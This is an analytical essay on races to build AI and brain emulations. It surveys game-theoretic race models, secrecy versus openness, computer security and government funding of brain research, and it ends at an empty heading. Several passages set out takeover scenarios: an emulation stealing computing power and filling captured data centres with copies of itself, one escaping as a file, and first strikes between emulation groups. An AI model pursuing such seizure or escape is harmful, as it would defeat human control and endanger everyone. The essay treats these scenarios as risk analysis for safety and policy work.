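In every row of the table, the danger is lowest when teams know no one's capability, not even their own. When skill counts for a lot, knowing everyone's capability is usually the most dangerous, because it leads to recklessness more often than knowing only one's own. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when its rivals are weak too. The chance that two teams both fall in the bottom tenth of the range is 1 in 100. When capabilities are public, even a very strong team takes big risks if its rival is close behind, and the chance that two teams' capabilities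 differ by less than a tenth of the range is 19 in 100.

The fourth row shows the opposite result. When enmity is moderate and skill counts for little, full knowledge is safer than private knowledge, because some teams learn that they are too far ahead or behind for a large risk to make sense. At an enmity of 0.5, private knowledge becomes the safer of the two when µ reaches about 1.7. The paper's abstract says without qualification that more knowledge means more danger, which is too strong, and Armstrong and colleagues discuss the exception themselves. They would encourage teams to share what they know when skill and enmity both count for little, and to keep it private otherwise, though they saw that secrecy could hinder trust. The abstract of the 2016 journal version was more careful, and made the policy lessons depend on whether the results held up in more realistic models.

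### More teams

Extra teams increase the danger when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and when every team knows all of them. When capabilities are public, this is because adding teams probably narrows the gap between the best two. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from about 10 to 22 per cent.

With private knowledge, the effect of adding teams depends on µ. At a µ of 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 per cent. At a µ of 5, it lowers the risk from 3 per cent to a little over 1, because only weak teams are reckless and at least one of five teams is very likely to be strong. Armstrong and colleagues did not think this was a good reason to split teams up, since the new teams would have to forget each other's capabilities. They preferred to encourage mergers, and also suggested building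 trust through joint projects and steering research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reached a similar conclusion about the number of competitors through a different mechanism. In their model, the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and dividing the pool among more firms shifts some resources from safety to speed. When the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate".

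In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the catastrophe harms every player equally whether a player waits or deploys, so it cancels out of the decision, and even an enormous disaster deters nobody. In the 2013 model, however, a team can make the world safer by letting a more careful rival win, so fear of disaster does restrain it unless the teams are evenly matched or enmity is at its maximum.

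### Adding luck

The team with the highest score always wins the 2013 race. Shulman and Armstrong had planned in 2011 to include random noise in development times, but the published model has none. Emery-Xu and colleagues put it back. In their version, if one state's score is ahead of the other's by *d*,

chance that the leading state wins = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × d)),

where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 73 per cent when it is 5 and 98 per cent when it is 20.

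Luck makes recklessness less attractive, since a state that drops its precautions may lose anyway. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that it also makes public knowledge safer than private knowledge, unless the race is highly decisive. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, the safer of the two changed at an *m* of 6. The 2013 formulas describe the limit in which luck plays no part, and for these values they give almost the same risk with public and private knowledge, about 49 per cent. The warning about public knowledge therefore holds only for highly decisive races, and even there the difference can be small. Not knowing one's own capability remained at least as safe as knowing it.

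The history of the atomic bomb fits this account fairly well. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. As the uncertainty shrank, the American project became more secretive and more willing to proceed without checking everything. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

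Emery-Xu and colleagues also discuss the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the United States, believing it was behind, quickly built its own. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Credible information might have prevented this. They use Sputnik as an example of information having the opposite effect, because a public success by a close rival made the American government hurry. These cases show that governments speed up when they feel threatened, but they are weaker evidence about accidents. The missile race was also partly a contest to have more weapons, which the model does not describe.

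In one extension of the model, the losing team also runs dangerous tests, so its precautions affect everyone's safety and each team has less reason to take precautions itself. The risk rises with the losing team's share of the danger, regardless of what the teams know.

### When rivals can respond

Teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so they cannot slow down in response to a rival slowing down or punish a rival that breaks a promise. In the online discussion *AI arms race*, a reader raised the related objection that a laboratory might invest much more in safety once its leaders came to believe their own work was dangerous, so knowing more about its progress could make it more careful.

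Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, studied two firms that can each stop development for good. Above a certain level of risk, each would stop if the other did. If each sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past a definite threshold, but if they find out slowly enough, both may race until disaster is certain. More transparency does not always help, because when firms are only moderately confident that their rival is rational, faster detection can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

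Their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), models firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. A firm that secretly races gains a lead before its rival notices. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed and detection takes six months, the lead is worth three months of full-speed work. At low risk, the firms race even if detection is almost immediate. At moderate risk, they can sustain restraint only if detection is quick enough. At high enough risk, they can hold back however long detection takes.

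This does not contradict Armstrong and colleagues, whose model involves a different kind of knowledge. In the 2013 model, teams learn how strong their rivals are before making their only choice, and having a close rival leads them to take more risks. In the newer models, they learn what their rivals are doing and can respond. An inspector who could confirm that a state had slowed down, without revealing how far it had got, would give rivals this useful knowledge while withholding some of the information that makes them take risks.

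Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also disagrees with the simple version of the 2013 result. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have agreed on. In Gan's main example, which is an assumed scenario and not a forecast, three racing laboratories get through the dangerous period of development in 18 months, while a common rule would stretch it to 69 months. A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partly.

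People in experiments behave roughly as the 2013 model predicts. In the model's equilibrium, the second team always plans to take fewer precautions than the leader. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also reacted to their opponent's earlier choices.

### Theft, treaties and harmful success

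The 2013 model does not include spying, but it implies that theft can cause an accident even if the thief never finishes development. If a rival steals enough of the leader's work to cut the lead from 0.2 to 0.05, the leader's safety level at an enmity of 0.5 falls from 0.4 to 0.1.

The model has no treaties either, though Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements as a way to escape the equilibrium. In *The IAEA Solution*, a later model, the state that is behind gives up one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides then sometimes have reason to keep the bargain without outside enforcement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a verified pause between the United States and China. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a state that cheats could advance faster each year. The agreement holds only while the other side would still have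 time to respond.

The model also leaves out harm that people do with a working AI. A dictator's conquest of the world with a perfectly safe AI would count as a success. The enmity parameter reflects how the losing teams view such an outcome, but the calculation excludes people outside the race.

The model assumes a trade-off between speed and safety. Commenting on Bostrom's 2014 version of the model in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 28*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage doubted that the trade-off is so clear-cut. He suggested that customers may reward careful companies, and that an AI that works closely with people may need to be safe to be useful. Another participant replied that such cases resolve themselves, so it makes sense to study the ones where incentives work against safety.

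### The same model with emulations

Armstrong and colleagues did not apply their model to brain emulation. What follows is an illustration with invented numbers.

Suppose the advance preparation that Salamon proposed halves the speed a team loses for each unit of safety. The leader's safety level is then Δ ÷ (0.5 × e), so a lead of 0.2 at an enmity of 0.5 gives safety of 0.8 instead of 0.4. This calculation covers only precautions that someone can take early.

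A disaster might also be milder. A badly made emulation that went mad would be terrible for the emulated person, but it need not hurt the rival team, which could carry on. *To regulate or not* (2019), a model of repeated safe and unsafe choices, likewise treats risk as falling on the reckless player. If the rushed project produced neuromorphic AI instead, the danger could again fall on everyone.

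Enmity probably depends more on who owns the technology than on which technology it is. A government would fear a rival's army of emulated soldiers even if they were all sane, just as it would fear a rival's obedient de novo AI.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 28* thought that emulations were more likely than de novo AI to produce a race, because copies would know at once that they were in a race, whereas AI developers could hide the last stages of their work. This argument applies only once emulations exist. Before then, rivals might know each other's position early on but lose track of it near the end, when a small lead would matter most, because a scanning programme is easier to spot than a finished scan.

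The importance of skill depends on which part of the technology matures last. If emulation needs thousands of microscopes, perhaps only two states can compete, and skipping tests will not make up for missing equipment. With a µ of 4, an enmity of 0.5 and public capabilities, the chance of disaster is 12 per cent. If computers and scans are plentiful and only one discovery in neuroscience is missing, five teams might compete, and a reckless one might gain a lot by running the first human emulation early. With a µ of 1 and the same enmity, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent.

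## 2012–2013: Secrecy, military funding and open research

In July 2013, a few months before the race model appeared, Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg submitted *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014). Eckersley was a computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American group that campaigns for privacy and free speech online. Sandberg, of the Future of Humanity Institute, had co-written the 2008 roadmap. They asked whether emulation had predictable features that might make it catastrophically dangerous, and whether any policy could make it safer.

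They concluded that the danger probably depends on the order in which the underlying technologies mature, and on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They tentatively advised researchers to work towards emulation openly, with published methods and free software. A government that expected a race would be inclined to keep the work secret.

### Why sooner might be safer

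Eckersley and Sandberg thought emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because computers would be slower and its effects more gradual. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, then after a delay of *D* years

emulations a fixed budget can run = emulations it could have run without the delay × 2^(D ÷ 2).

After a ten-year delay, the same money buys 32 times as many emulations, and after a twenty-year delay, about a thousand times as many. The owner could instead use the extra computing power to run fewer emulations faster.

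As an invented example, suppose that when the first emulation works, the computers to run it at human speed cost $1 billion and last five years. Running it would then cost $200 million a year, 2,000 times as much as an engineer on $100,000, and hardly anyone would want a second one. The price would have to halve about 11 times to match the engineer's salary, which would take 22 years. Legislators and diplomats could use those years to observe a handful of emulations and debate what to allow. If the same discovery came 22 years later, the first emulation would compete with the engineer immediately, and a government with $1 billion could run about 2,000 copies.

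Eckersley returned to the argument two years later in an interview with Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker. According to *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015), he thought that promoting neuroscience aimed at emulation could reduce the risks of AGI, and that emulations developed earlier would run more slowly. He also suggested that Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, might end before neuroscientists knew enough to emulate a brain, in which case further delay would add little danger. But he did not expect progress in hardware to stop altogether. The brain is small and uses very little power, which is some evidence that engineers could find other ways to improve computers.

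The 2011 workshop opposed accelerating emulation because of the feared effect on machine superintelligence. Eckersley and Sandberg's advice seems to contradict this, but they were comparing early emulation with late emulation.

The argument is also a less useful guide to policy than it was in 2013. If computing power per dollar has doubled every two years since then, the same budget now buys roughly a hundred times as much. Companies have filled data centres with chips for de novo AI, and a government could requisition them on the day an emulation first worked. An emulation in 2030 might still be safer than one in 2050, but the slow start that was possible in 2013 no longer is.

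### Scanning brains before understanding them

Eckersley and Sandberg suggested that emulation might also be safer if laboratories scanned brains before neuroscientists fully understood them, because the initial population of emulations would be larger. They considered this prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario.

This is probably because, if understanding comes first, the software is ready when a laboratory scans its first brain. That person's emulation is then the only one in the world, and its copies can multiply until somebody scans another brain. If scanning comes first, laboratories may have thousands of scans on file by the time anyone works out how to run them. Emulations of thousands of different people could then start at about the same time, and no single lineage would have a head start.

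Scanning more people makes it more likely that at least one of them is dangerous. Eckersley's 2015 list of risks included the possibility that people with dangerous personality traits might gain power through emulation. Suppose one person in a hundred has such traits and nobody can screen for them. With a single scan, there is a 1 per cent chance that the only emulation is dangerous, and there would be no other emulations to oppose it. With a thousand scans, at least one emulation is almost certain to be dangerous, but the others would outnumber the dangerous ones by about 99 to 1. That is safer only if the majority can defend its computers against the minority. If screening is possible, a single scan has another advantage, because a project that needs only one person can spend years choosing her.

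To spread power, the scans would also have to belong to many different owners, or to the people scanned. A government with a thousand scans in its archive could choose to run only one loyal officer's scan.

This suggestion is hard to reconcile with Hanson's view that the transition would be most disruptive if cell modelling matured last. Early scanning makes that order more likely, and whoever completed the cell models could then run every archived scan at once. Expensive computers would prevent this, but they would also limit the initial population. With hardware for only ten emulations, a thousand scans would at first widen the choice of people to run without increasing the population.

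### When computing can be stolen

Much of the paper's conclusion depends on what Eckersley and Sandberg called property rights in CPU cycles, meaning the right to decide what a computer's processor computes and to keep others from using it. They thought emulation would be comparatively safe if these rights could be enforced, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if cycles were easy to steal.

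Stolen computers would be more useful to emulations than to present-day criminals. Eckersley pointed out in 2015 that power now depends on management as well as money, so a billionaire who leads badly will probably build an unsuccessful organisation. An emulation could use new computers to run copies of itself that shared its goals, so a thousand times the resources might give it a thousand times the capacity. If it seized a rival's data centre, it could fill the machines with copies and have them try to break into the next one.

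Such attacks would spread like an infection. If each captured computer leads to *c* further captures a day, and its owners take *t* days to recover it, then

further captures per captured computer = c × t.

If a captured computer captures another every ten days and is recovered after five, it captures 0.5 others on average, and the attack dies out after taking an average of two computers. If recovery takes 20 days, it captures two others, and the number of captures doubles with every round until the attackers run out of vulnerable machines. A modest change in how quickly defenders recover computers can therefore determine whether an attack stays small or keeps spreading.

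One of the paper's scenarios is titled "The Attacker Always Wins", according to *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a discussion on the forum of a collaborative science-fiction project. A forum member reasonably objected that good defences against human attackers would not be enough if de novo AI arrived well before emulation, because the AI might easily hack or enslave emulations. De novo AI has come first, and any future emulation would have to exist alongside it.

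Weak defences can also start a war that nobody wants. Eckersley told Open Philanthropy that groups of emulations with reason to fear each other may have an incentive to attack first, and that such attacks may escalate in unexpected ways. Let peace be worth 1 to a group, being attacked first 0, and attacking first some value *a* in between. If the group thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival will attack, waiting is worth 1 − p, so it attacks when

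p > 1 − a.

If a successful first strike preserves nine-tenths of the value of peace, a group will strike when it thinks the chance of being attacked is just over 10 per cent. If good defences reduce the value of a first strike to three-tenths, the group will strike only when it thinks an attack is more than 70 per cent likely. Better computer security can therefore keep the peace between groups even if they trust each other no more than before.

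Speed would add to the danger, since human diplomats would be too slow to clear up a misunderstanding. A group might move backup copies to a hidden site only to protect them, but doing so would also remove a reason not to attack.

A de novo AI could use stolen computers in the same way, so insecure computers make both races more dangerous. The argument is not a reason to think one race is safer than the other.

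### Open or secret

Eckersley and Sandberg gave opposite advice for the two cases. If people can secure the computers that run emulations, openness would probably make the technology safer. Many groups could then have emulations without being able to seize each other's machines, and no government would have a monopoly. Outsiders could also check the software for errors or for hidden functions that gave its makers control.

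If computer insecurity is "deep and unavoidable", openness may be more dangerous. Anyone who could steal computing power could use the published methods to fill it with emulations, and every new group would be another possible attacker. Secrecy would at least limit the number of groups.

The two researchers leaned towards openness because they saw some arguments that computers can be kept secure. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a research agenda for AI safety, also said that cryptography seems to favour defenders. Each extra bit in a secret key doubles the work of guessing it but adds almost no work for the key's owner. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so a machine that tried 10^18 of them every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. *Research Priorities* expressed less confidence in computer security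 in general, warning that systems would become more complex and that AI-based cyberattacks might be extremely effective.

Attackers usually go around encryption instead of breaking it. Eckersley said in 2015 that engineers could build computers that were "encrypted all the way down", but that nobody did so because they were less convenient. Companies often encrypted data on its way to a cloud server, but the server then processed it unencrypted. A server running an emulation this way would have to process it unencrypted continuously, so whoever controlled the server could copy or alter the emulated person. Cryptographers know how to compute on encrypted data, but their methods can slow a program down by a factor of thousands or more.

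Habits can change quickly, though. In the year after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, the share of mail providers that encrypted messages to other providers rose from about a third to two-thirds. Eckersley thought EFF had helped by publishing scorecards showing which companies encrypted these messages. The technology already existed, but the providers had lacked a reason to use it.

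Eckersley's remarks on surveillance also suggest a reason to distrust secret programmes, though he did not apply them to emulation. The court that oversaw the US National Security Agency worked in secret, approved most requests and often had few details of what it was approving. The United States also lacked a good system for protecting whistleblowers, especially those with security clearances. A secret emulation programme would probably have similar overseers, who depended on the programme for information, and the emulated people could not complain to anyone outside it.

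Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes emulation, expects the early stages of the work to be open-source. It also expects that an emulation intent on causing destruction would "light up like a beacon on the map" because of its power use and hardware purchases. How visible emulations would be depends on how many there are and how fast they run. One emulation might run on about a thousand AI chips, which would draw roughly a megawatt, a small amount for a large data centre. A thousand emulations would need the output of a large power station.

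A more serious objection to openness is that a secret programme can read everything that open researchers publish while keeping its own discoveries secret. Openness limits the programme's lead only if the open researchers are more productive, as they were in cryptography. British government cryptographers invented public-key encryption in secret in the early 1970s, but academics published the same idea within a few years and built an industry on it. Cryptography research is cheap, however, while emulation may need thousands of microscopes. A government that bought them could get much further beyond the published work than a few government cryptographers could.

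### What the software flaws of 2026 change

Researchers found a record number of software flaws in 2026, many of them with the help of AI. If attackers exploit a fixed share of known flaws, doubling the number of known flaws doubles the number they exploit.

This weakens the case for openness in one way. Many of these flaws had presumably existed for years, so existing software was less secure than it looked. An emulation project that relied on ordinary operating systems would have been exposed to attackers who found the flaws first.

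But a count of discovered flaws does not show whether insecurity is unavoidable, because finding a flaw is the first step towards fixing it. More useful measures would be how long flaws remain unfixed and whether careful maintenance eventually makes them rare. Software could become much safer after a few bad years if AI finds flaws faster than programmers introduce them, but the flaws may never run out if AI also produces new code faster than anyone can check it.

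Keeping the code secret would not help much either. AI can search a program for flaws without its source code, so secrecy hinders attackers less than it used to, and it still stops friendly outsiders from checking the program.

An emulation project could also choose software that is easier to secure. In 2009 researchers completed a mathematical proof that seL4, the core of a small operating system, met its specification. The proof took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code, but AI has since greatly reduced the work such proofs require. Such a proof doesn't protect against altered chips or a bribed technician.

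On balance, the flaws of 2026 are a better reason to protect brain scans than to hide the research. Eckersley and Sandberg recommended open scientific methods and open software, but a scan is neither. It could become a person, and once someone had published it, that person could never be sure that no one was running her without her consent.

### Publishing methods and revealing progress

A laboratory can publish its methods without revealing how far ahead it is. It might release all its software but hide how many microscopes it owns and how well its latest emulated monkey behaves. A government can also announce a success without revealing its methods.

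In the 2013 race model, learning that a rival is close can make a team more reckless. Publishing methods instead shrinks the leader's lead, which leaves it less room for precautions. Openness could therefore make the race more dangerous but its outcome less one-sided. Eckersley and Sandberg's advice is easiest to defend if the worst danger is that one government has emulations and nobody else does.

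In a later version of his 2013 essay, Tomasik discussed Bostrom's argument that competing AI teams would not share what they learned about controlling AI. He pointed out that they would not share what they learned about making it more capable either, which would slow them down, so the net effect on safety was unclear. Both were writing about AI in general. Safety knowledge might be easier to separate from capability knowledge in brain emulation, since a psychological test for choosing whom to scan does not help with slicing brain tissue. Rivals could publish such tests without giving away much of a lead.

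A friend had warned Tomasik that public discussion of an AI arms race might lead governments to take the idea more seriously and start one earlier. Tomasik thought the risk was fairly small, because powerful AI was already familiar from popular films. He also argued that governments would need to understand the technology before they could decide how to verify an agreement, and that they were more likely to cooperate than panic if they thought about it decades ahead. He admitted that the views he heard might be a biased sample, since military analysts who think public discussion is dangerous do not take part in it. If silence turned out to be wiser, people could still promote international cooperation for other reasons.

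Officials were much less familiar with emulation than with AI, so the warning applied more strongly to emulation. A paper describing armies of copied soldiers might have given a defence ministry an idea it would not otherwise have had. But the same papers described how such an army could go wrong, and a ministry that thought of the idea itself might not have considered those risks.

### When governments take over private projects

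Tomasik did not expect armed forces to leave AI to private companies. He thought the American military would at some point confiscate the project from a company such as Google or Facebook, unless the military was already ahead in secret. He admitted that the government was slow with computer technology, but thought some of its agencies were at the cutting edge. He also cited the government's record with the Manhattan Project, the space race and ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

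He thought a private project might escape takeover if an intelligence explosion happened before officials realised what was coming, if the developers stayed hidden long enough, or if they moved to a country where nobody could seize the project. But better surveillance would make hiding harder, and he suspected that other states would shut down such a refuge, much as they act against terrorism.

Tomasik thought a race between governments could easily be better than one among a dozen private developers, who might find it impossible to coordinate. Governments could also suspend private development. But officials might not understand the risks, or might use AI and robots for totalitarian purposes, and hostility between countries would make both more likely. Private developers would also have a reason to speed up once governments took the race seriously.

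Private companies still build the most capable AI in 2026, so the takeover Tomasik expected has not happened. But he wrote only that militaries would not let companies do this indefinitely, which makes the prediction hard to refute.

His essay does not mention emulation, and a government trying to seize an emulation project would face some different problems. The scanning stage would be easy to take over, because a building full of microscopes cannot move abroad. The finished emulation could escape as a file, or stay and refuse to work. It would have the loyalties of the person scanned, who might be the company's founder and bitterly oppose the seizure. The government would therefore gain more from the method than from the emulation, because it could use the method to scan people it chose.

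If the method were already public, a government would have much less to confiscate and no need to raid a laboratory for software that was freely available. The openness that Eckersley and Sandberg recommended would therefore also help protect the laboratory, but a government could still start its own programme.

### Sandberg on ethics and policy

In the same year Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, considered how ethical problems should affect policy on developing emulation. He started with animal emulations, which would come well before the first human one. Nobody knows whether an emulated mouse can suffer, so he proposed that researchers assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it as they would treat a real mouse. The publisher's announcement, *Can software suffer?*, says the paper ranges from experiments on the simplest animals to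 the implications for all of humanity.

Some philosophers would go further than Sandberg's rule. Gizmodo reported that Sandberg pointed to Thomas Metzinger, who argued in 2003 that developing software that can suffer would be deeply unethical. Metzinger compared it to genetically engineering infants with mental disabilities to study them.

A race would put particular pressure on rules like Sandberg's. The race model relies on a government having some selfish reason to avoid an accident that would kill its own citizens, but a government has no such reason to spare an emulated animal. If one laboratory spends months making its emulated mice comfortable and another does not, the second moves ahead and only the mice are worse off. Competition could therefore weaken ethical precautions before it weakened precautions against catastrophe, and could do so faster in a secret programme that answered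 to no outside ethics committee. This is an inference from the race model, not a claim Sandberg makes.

### Who was paying for brain research

Governments were already spending large sums on brain research, some of it military, when these proposals were written. None of the programmes described below aimed to copy a particular person's brain, and none was a response to the idea of a race for emulation.

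SyNAPSE was the military programme closest to brain emulation. Through it, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative technology for the armed forces, paid two teams to develop electronics modelled on the mammalian brain, partly for use in robots. By 2011 DARPA had committed about $42 million to a team led by IBM and $34.5 million to another led by HRL Laboratories, a private research company in California.

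In November 2012, IBM's project leader announced a simulation with 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses. It ran 1,542 times slower than real time on a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The simulation had more neurons than a human brain, which has about 86 billion, but they were far simpler, and their connections did not come from a scan of anyone's brain. The result therefore showed how much computing power was available but did not show that emulation was close.

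IBM's 2014 chip had a million simple neurons and 256 million synapses, and used about 70 milliwatts. Matching the hundred trillion or so synapses of a human brain would take roughly 390,000 of these chips, which would use about 27 kilowatts. They could not run an emulation, because their neurons leave out too much. But if engineers ever ran emulations on hardware this efficient, the power use that Carboncopies called a beacon would be very hard to detect.

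Participants in the 2011 workshop had worried that work on emulation would lead to neuromorphic AI by accident, but DARPA, a military agency, was already funding neuromorphic AI deliberately through SyNAPSE.

The BRAIN Initiative was larger and more civilian. President Barack Obama announced it on 2 April 2013 as a programme to develop new tools for studying the brain. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2013) quoted his appeal for a level of research "not seen since the height of the Space Race". That race was a contest between rival states, but Obama named no rival, and the aims he gave were jobs, better products and treatments for Alzheimer's disease.

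DARPA was to receive the largest share of federal money for the BRAIN Initiative in its first year. According to AIP's *Administration's BRAIN Initiative* (2013), the president planned to ask Congress for $110 million, of which DARPA would get $50 million, the National Science Foundation $20 million and the National Institutes of Health the other $40 million. That gave the military about 45 per cent. Live Science's *President's Budget Would Double Funding for BRAIN Initiative* reported that the next year's budget proposal raised DARPA's part to $80 million out of $200 million, or 40 per cent, and gave the National Institutes of Health the largest share, $100 million. For comparison, Tomasik cited a talk in which the physicist Jürgen Altmann put the military share of the American nanotechnology programme at about 30 per cent, or $460 million, in 2008.

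The military can fund a large share of brain research without running a secret weapons programme. Diálogo Américas' *Better Understanding of Human Brain Supports National Security* (2013) gave DARPA's goal as understanding the brain's dynamic functions and demonstrating "breakthrough applications" of what it learned. But better ways of recording from neurons would also help anyone who later wanted to model them for an emulation, so a government could pay for much of the groundwork without ever deciding to join a race for emulation.

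Europe's Human Brain Project, which ran from October 2013 to September 2023, had ambitions closer to emulation. Henry Markram, its first director, had said in 2009 that a detailed artificial human brain could exist within ten years. The project aimed for a general model of the brain rather than a copy of a particular person's, and it ended without producing an artificial human brain.

Most of the project's European money came from a research programme that required an exclusive focus on civil applications. This requirement applied to the scientists who received the grants, but a defence ministry could still read their publications and use the results. A civilian programme with open results therefore limits who does the research more than who benefits from it, and the same would be true of the open emulation project that Eckersley and Sandberg wanted.

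In the United States, the bioethicists Michael Tennison and Jonathan Moreno discussed military interest in brain research in *Neuroscience, Ethics, and National Security* (2012). They covered brain-machine interfaces, soldier enhancement and lie detection, but not emulation. They warned that the goals of science and national security may conflict. Scientists want to validate a finding thoroughly, while security agencies look for the most promising thing they can deploy, so an agency might use a new technology before anyone had properly tested it. An agency that would do this with a lie detector would be under much more pressure to do it with the first working emulation if it believed a rival was close to having its own.

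## 2014–2026: Later judgements on emulation, races and coordination

Much of the early disagreement stemmed from different views on which part of the technology would mature last, since that determines how suddenly emulations would arrive. Sandberg (2014) tried to quantify this in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*.

### Computing, scanning or neuroscience

A Monte Carlo model draws uncertain quantities at random many times over and counts the results. Sandberg generated 100,000 possible futures, in each of which emulation has to wait for the slowest of three inputs:

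arrival = latest of (date of sufficient computing, date of scanning, date of neuroscience).

For computing, he drew at random the amount of biological detail an emulation needs, a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a path for computer prices that eventually levels off. He assumed that serious work on scanning would begin within the next 30 years and take about a decade. He gave the widest range of dates to neuroscience, which has to turn the scan into a working emulation, because nobody can say how long such an open-ended problem will take.

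In a fifth of the modelled futures, computing never became good enough for brain emulation. In the rest, emulation arrived before 2064 half the time and before 2040 only 2.4 per cent of the time. Computing was the last requirement to be met in 56 per cent of cases, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent.

The 2008 roadmap had pointed out that there will be plenty of warning if computing is the last required technology to mature, but perhaps very little if neuroscience is. Sandberg added that a breakthrough in neuroscience might follow a long period in which the field seemed to make no progress and hardly anyone was watching it. If scanning matures last, a great many emulations may be copied from a few brains.

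Sandberg also calculated the "overshoot", the number of emulations that $1 million of computing can run when the first one becomes possible. If computing is the last input needed, the overshoot is at most one. Otherwise it can be huge. It is below 1,000 in half of the futures but reaches several billion in a quarter of them, mostly because the brain turns out to be simple and somebody discovers this after decades of falling computer prices. Whoever discovered this would have an enormous workforce almost at once. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take these extremes.

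He warned that the model mostly combined his own guesses. Its most important result also changes with the data on computer prices. With an older set, neuroscience came last in 51 per cent of cases and computing in only 32. A government therefore cannot use the model to predict whether it will get a warning. With either set, though, the model gives at least a one in three chance that neuroscience comes last and the warning is short.

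### Two dangerous transitions instead of one

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom pointed out that developing emulation first means surviving two dangerous transitions: the arrival of emulations and then the arrival of superhuman AI, which the emulations might build. He thought emulations would probably make the second transition safer but would add the risk of the first, and he found it very unclear which route was more dangerous overall. In his view, only someone quite pessimistic about how ordinary humans would handle AI had good reason to prefer emulation first.

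His conclusion depends on whether emulations would reduce the risk from AI by more than their own arrival adds. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe from AI is 20 per cent if ordinary people have to manage it, and 12 per cent if emulations help them. Developing emulations first is then safer only if their arrival carries a risk of catastrophe below about 9 per cent. A race to produce the first emulation could easily raise the risk above that level.

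Bostrom wanted rivals to collaborate because he thought it would reduce haste, leave more room for safety work and make violent conflict less likely. He proposed a principle that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity, and thought people would more readily promise to share the gains before anyone knew who would win them. His advice applied to superintelligence reached by any route, and he did not design a treaty for emulation.

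Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) assumes that emulations become cheap while regulation stays light, since places that restricted them would soon fall behind. War is a minor subject in the book. The Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) summarises a talk about the book in which Hanson expected the transition to take less than a decade and mentioned job losses as something to prepare for. A decade is a short time for diplomacy, given that the test ban talks that ended in 1963 took about five years even though governments already understood the technology.

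### What two workshops hoped for

AI was advancing quickly by March 2019, when Carboncopies held a workshop on emulation and AI safety. Randal Koene, the organisation's founder, asked whether emulation would help people keep up with AI or add a new danger, such as a single malicious emulation with power over everybody else. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarised the answers, which were not encouraging. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of organisations that study existential risk, said that using emulation to keep up with AI was like helping horses compete with cars. He also worried about emulations giving up part of their humanity for some other advantage, which is close to what Shulman had feared from competition in 2010. Ben Goertzel thought emulation was a terrible way to develop self-improving AI, since engineers could do better by designing it.

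Tallinn ended by calling for more coordination and cooperation in research. Goertzel wanted democratic control of AI and complained that the people in charge were the corporate and military leaders who had happened to take over. Wiley's summary contains no proposal for an agreement between states.

Four years later, about thirty researchers met in Oxfordshire at a workshop that Sandberg chaired with Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies. Many people now expected AGI much sooner, and some wondered whether a concerted effort could bring emulation forward too. The organisers listed what this would require: AGI must not be extremely close, money and effort must be able to speed up emulation greatly, and the effort must not create other dangers.

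Participants hoped that emulations, which might be easier to align with human interests than other AI, could help to solve the alignment problem, and that the research leading to them would provide new methods for supervising AI and giving it human feedback. Robert McIntyre, of the brain preservation company Nectome, thought a human upload might be possible within five years, and believed a project could scan every synapse in a human brain in a year for less than $100 million. Jacob Cannell was less hopeful, arguing that emulation would make economic sense only if it cost no more in total than AGI.

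The participants feared that AI might lead to totalitarian regimes, but the eight projects they presented were technical, and none concerned relations between states. The three that won the participants' vote were a survey of brain imaging methods, an attempt to emulate a very simple set of neurons, and a study of how brain-computer interfaces might help AI safety. They received grants of $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000.

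One speaker, Lisa Thiergart, who worked on AI alignment, thought researchers should consider keeping technical insights about emulation confidential. She had cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five. Eckersley and Sandberg had favoured openness partly to prevent a monopoly, but Thiergart worried about the spread of dangerous knowledge. On her timeline, that knowledge might matter well before anybody had an emulation to monopolise.

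### If the parts are useful before the whole

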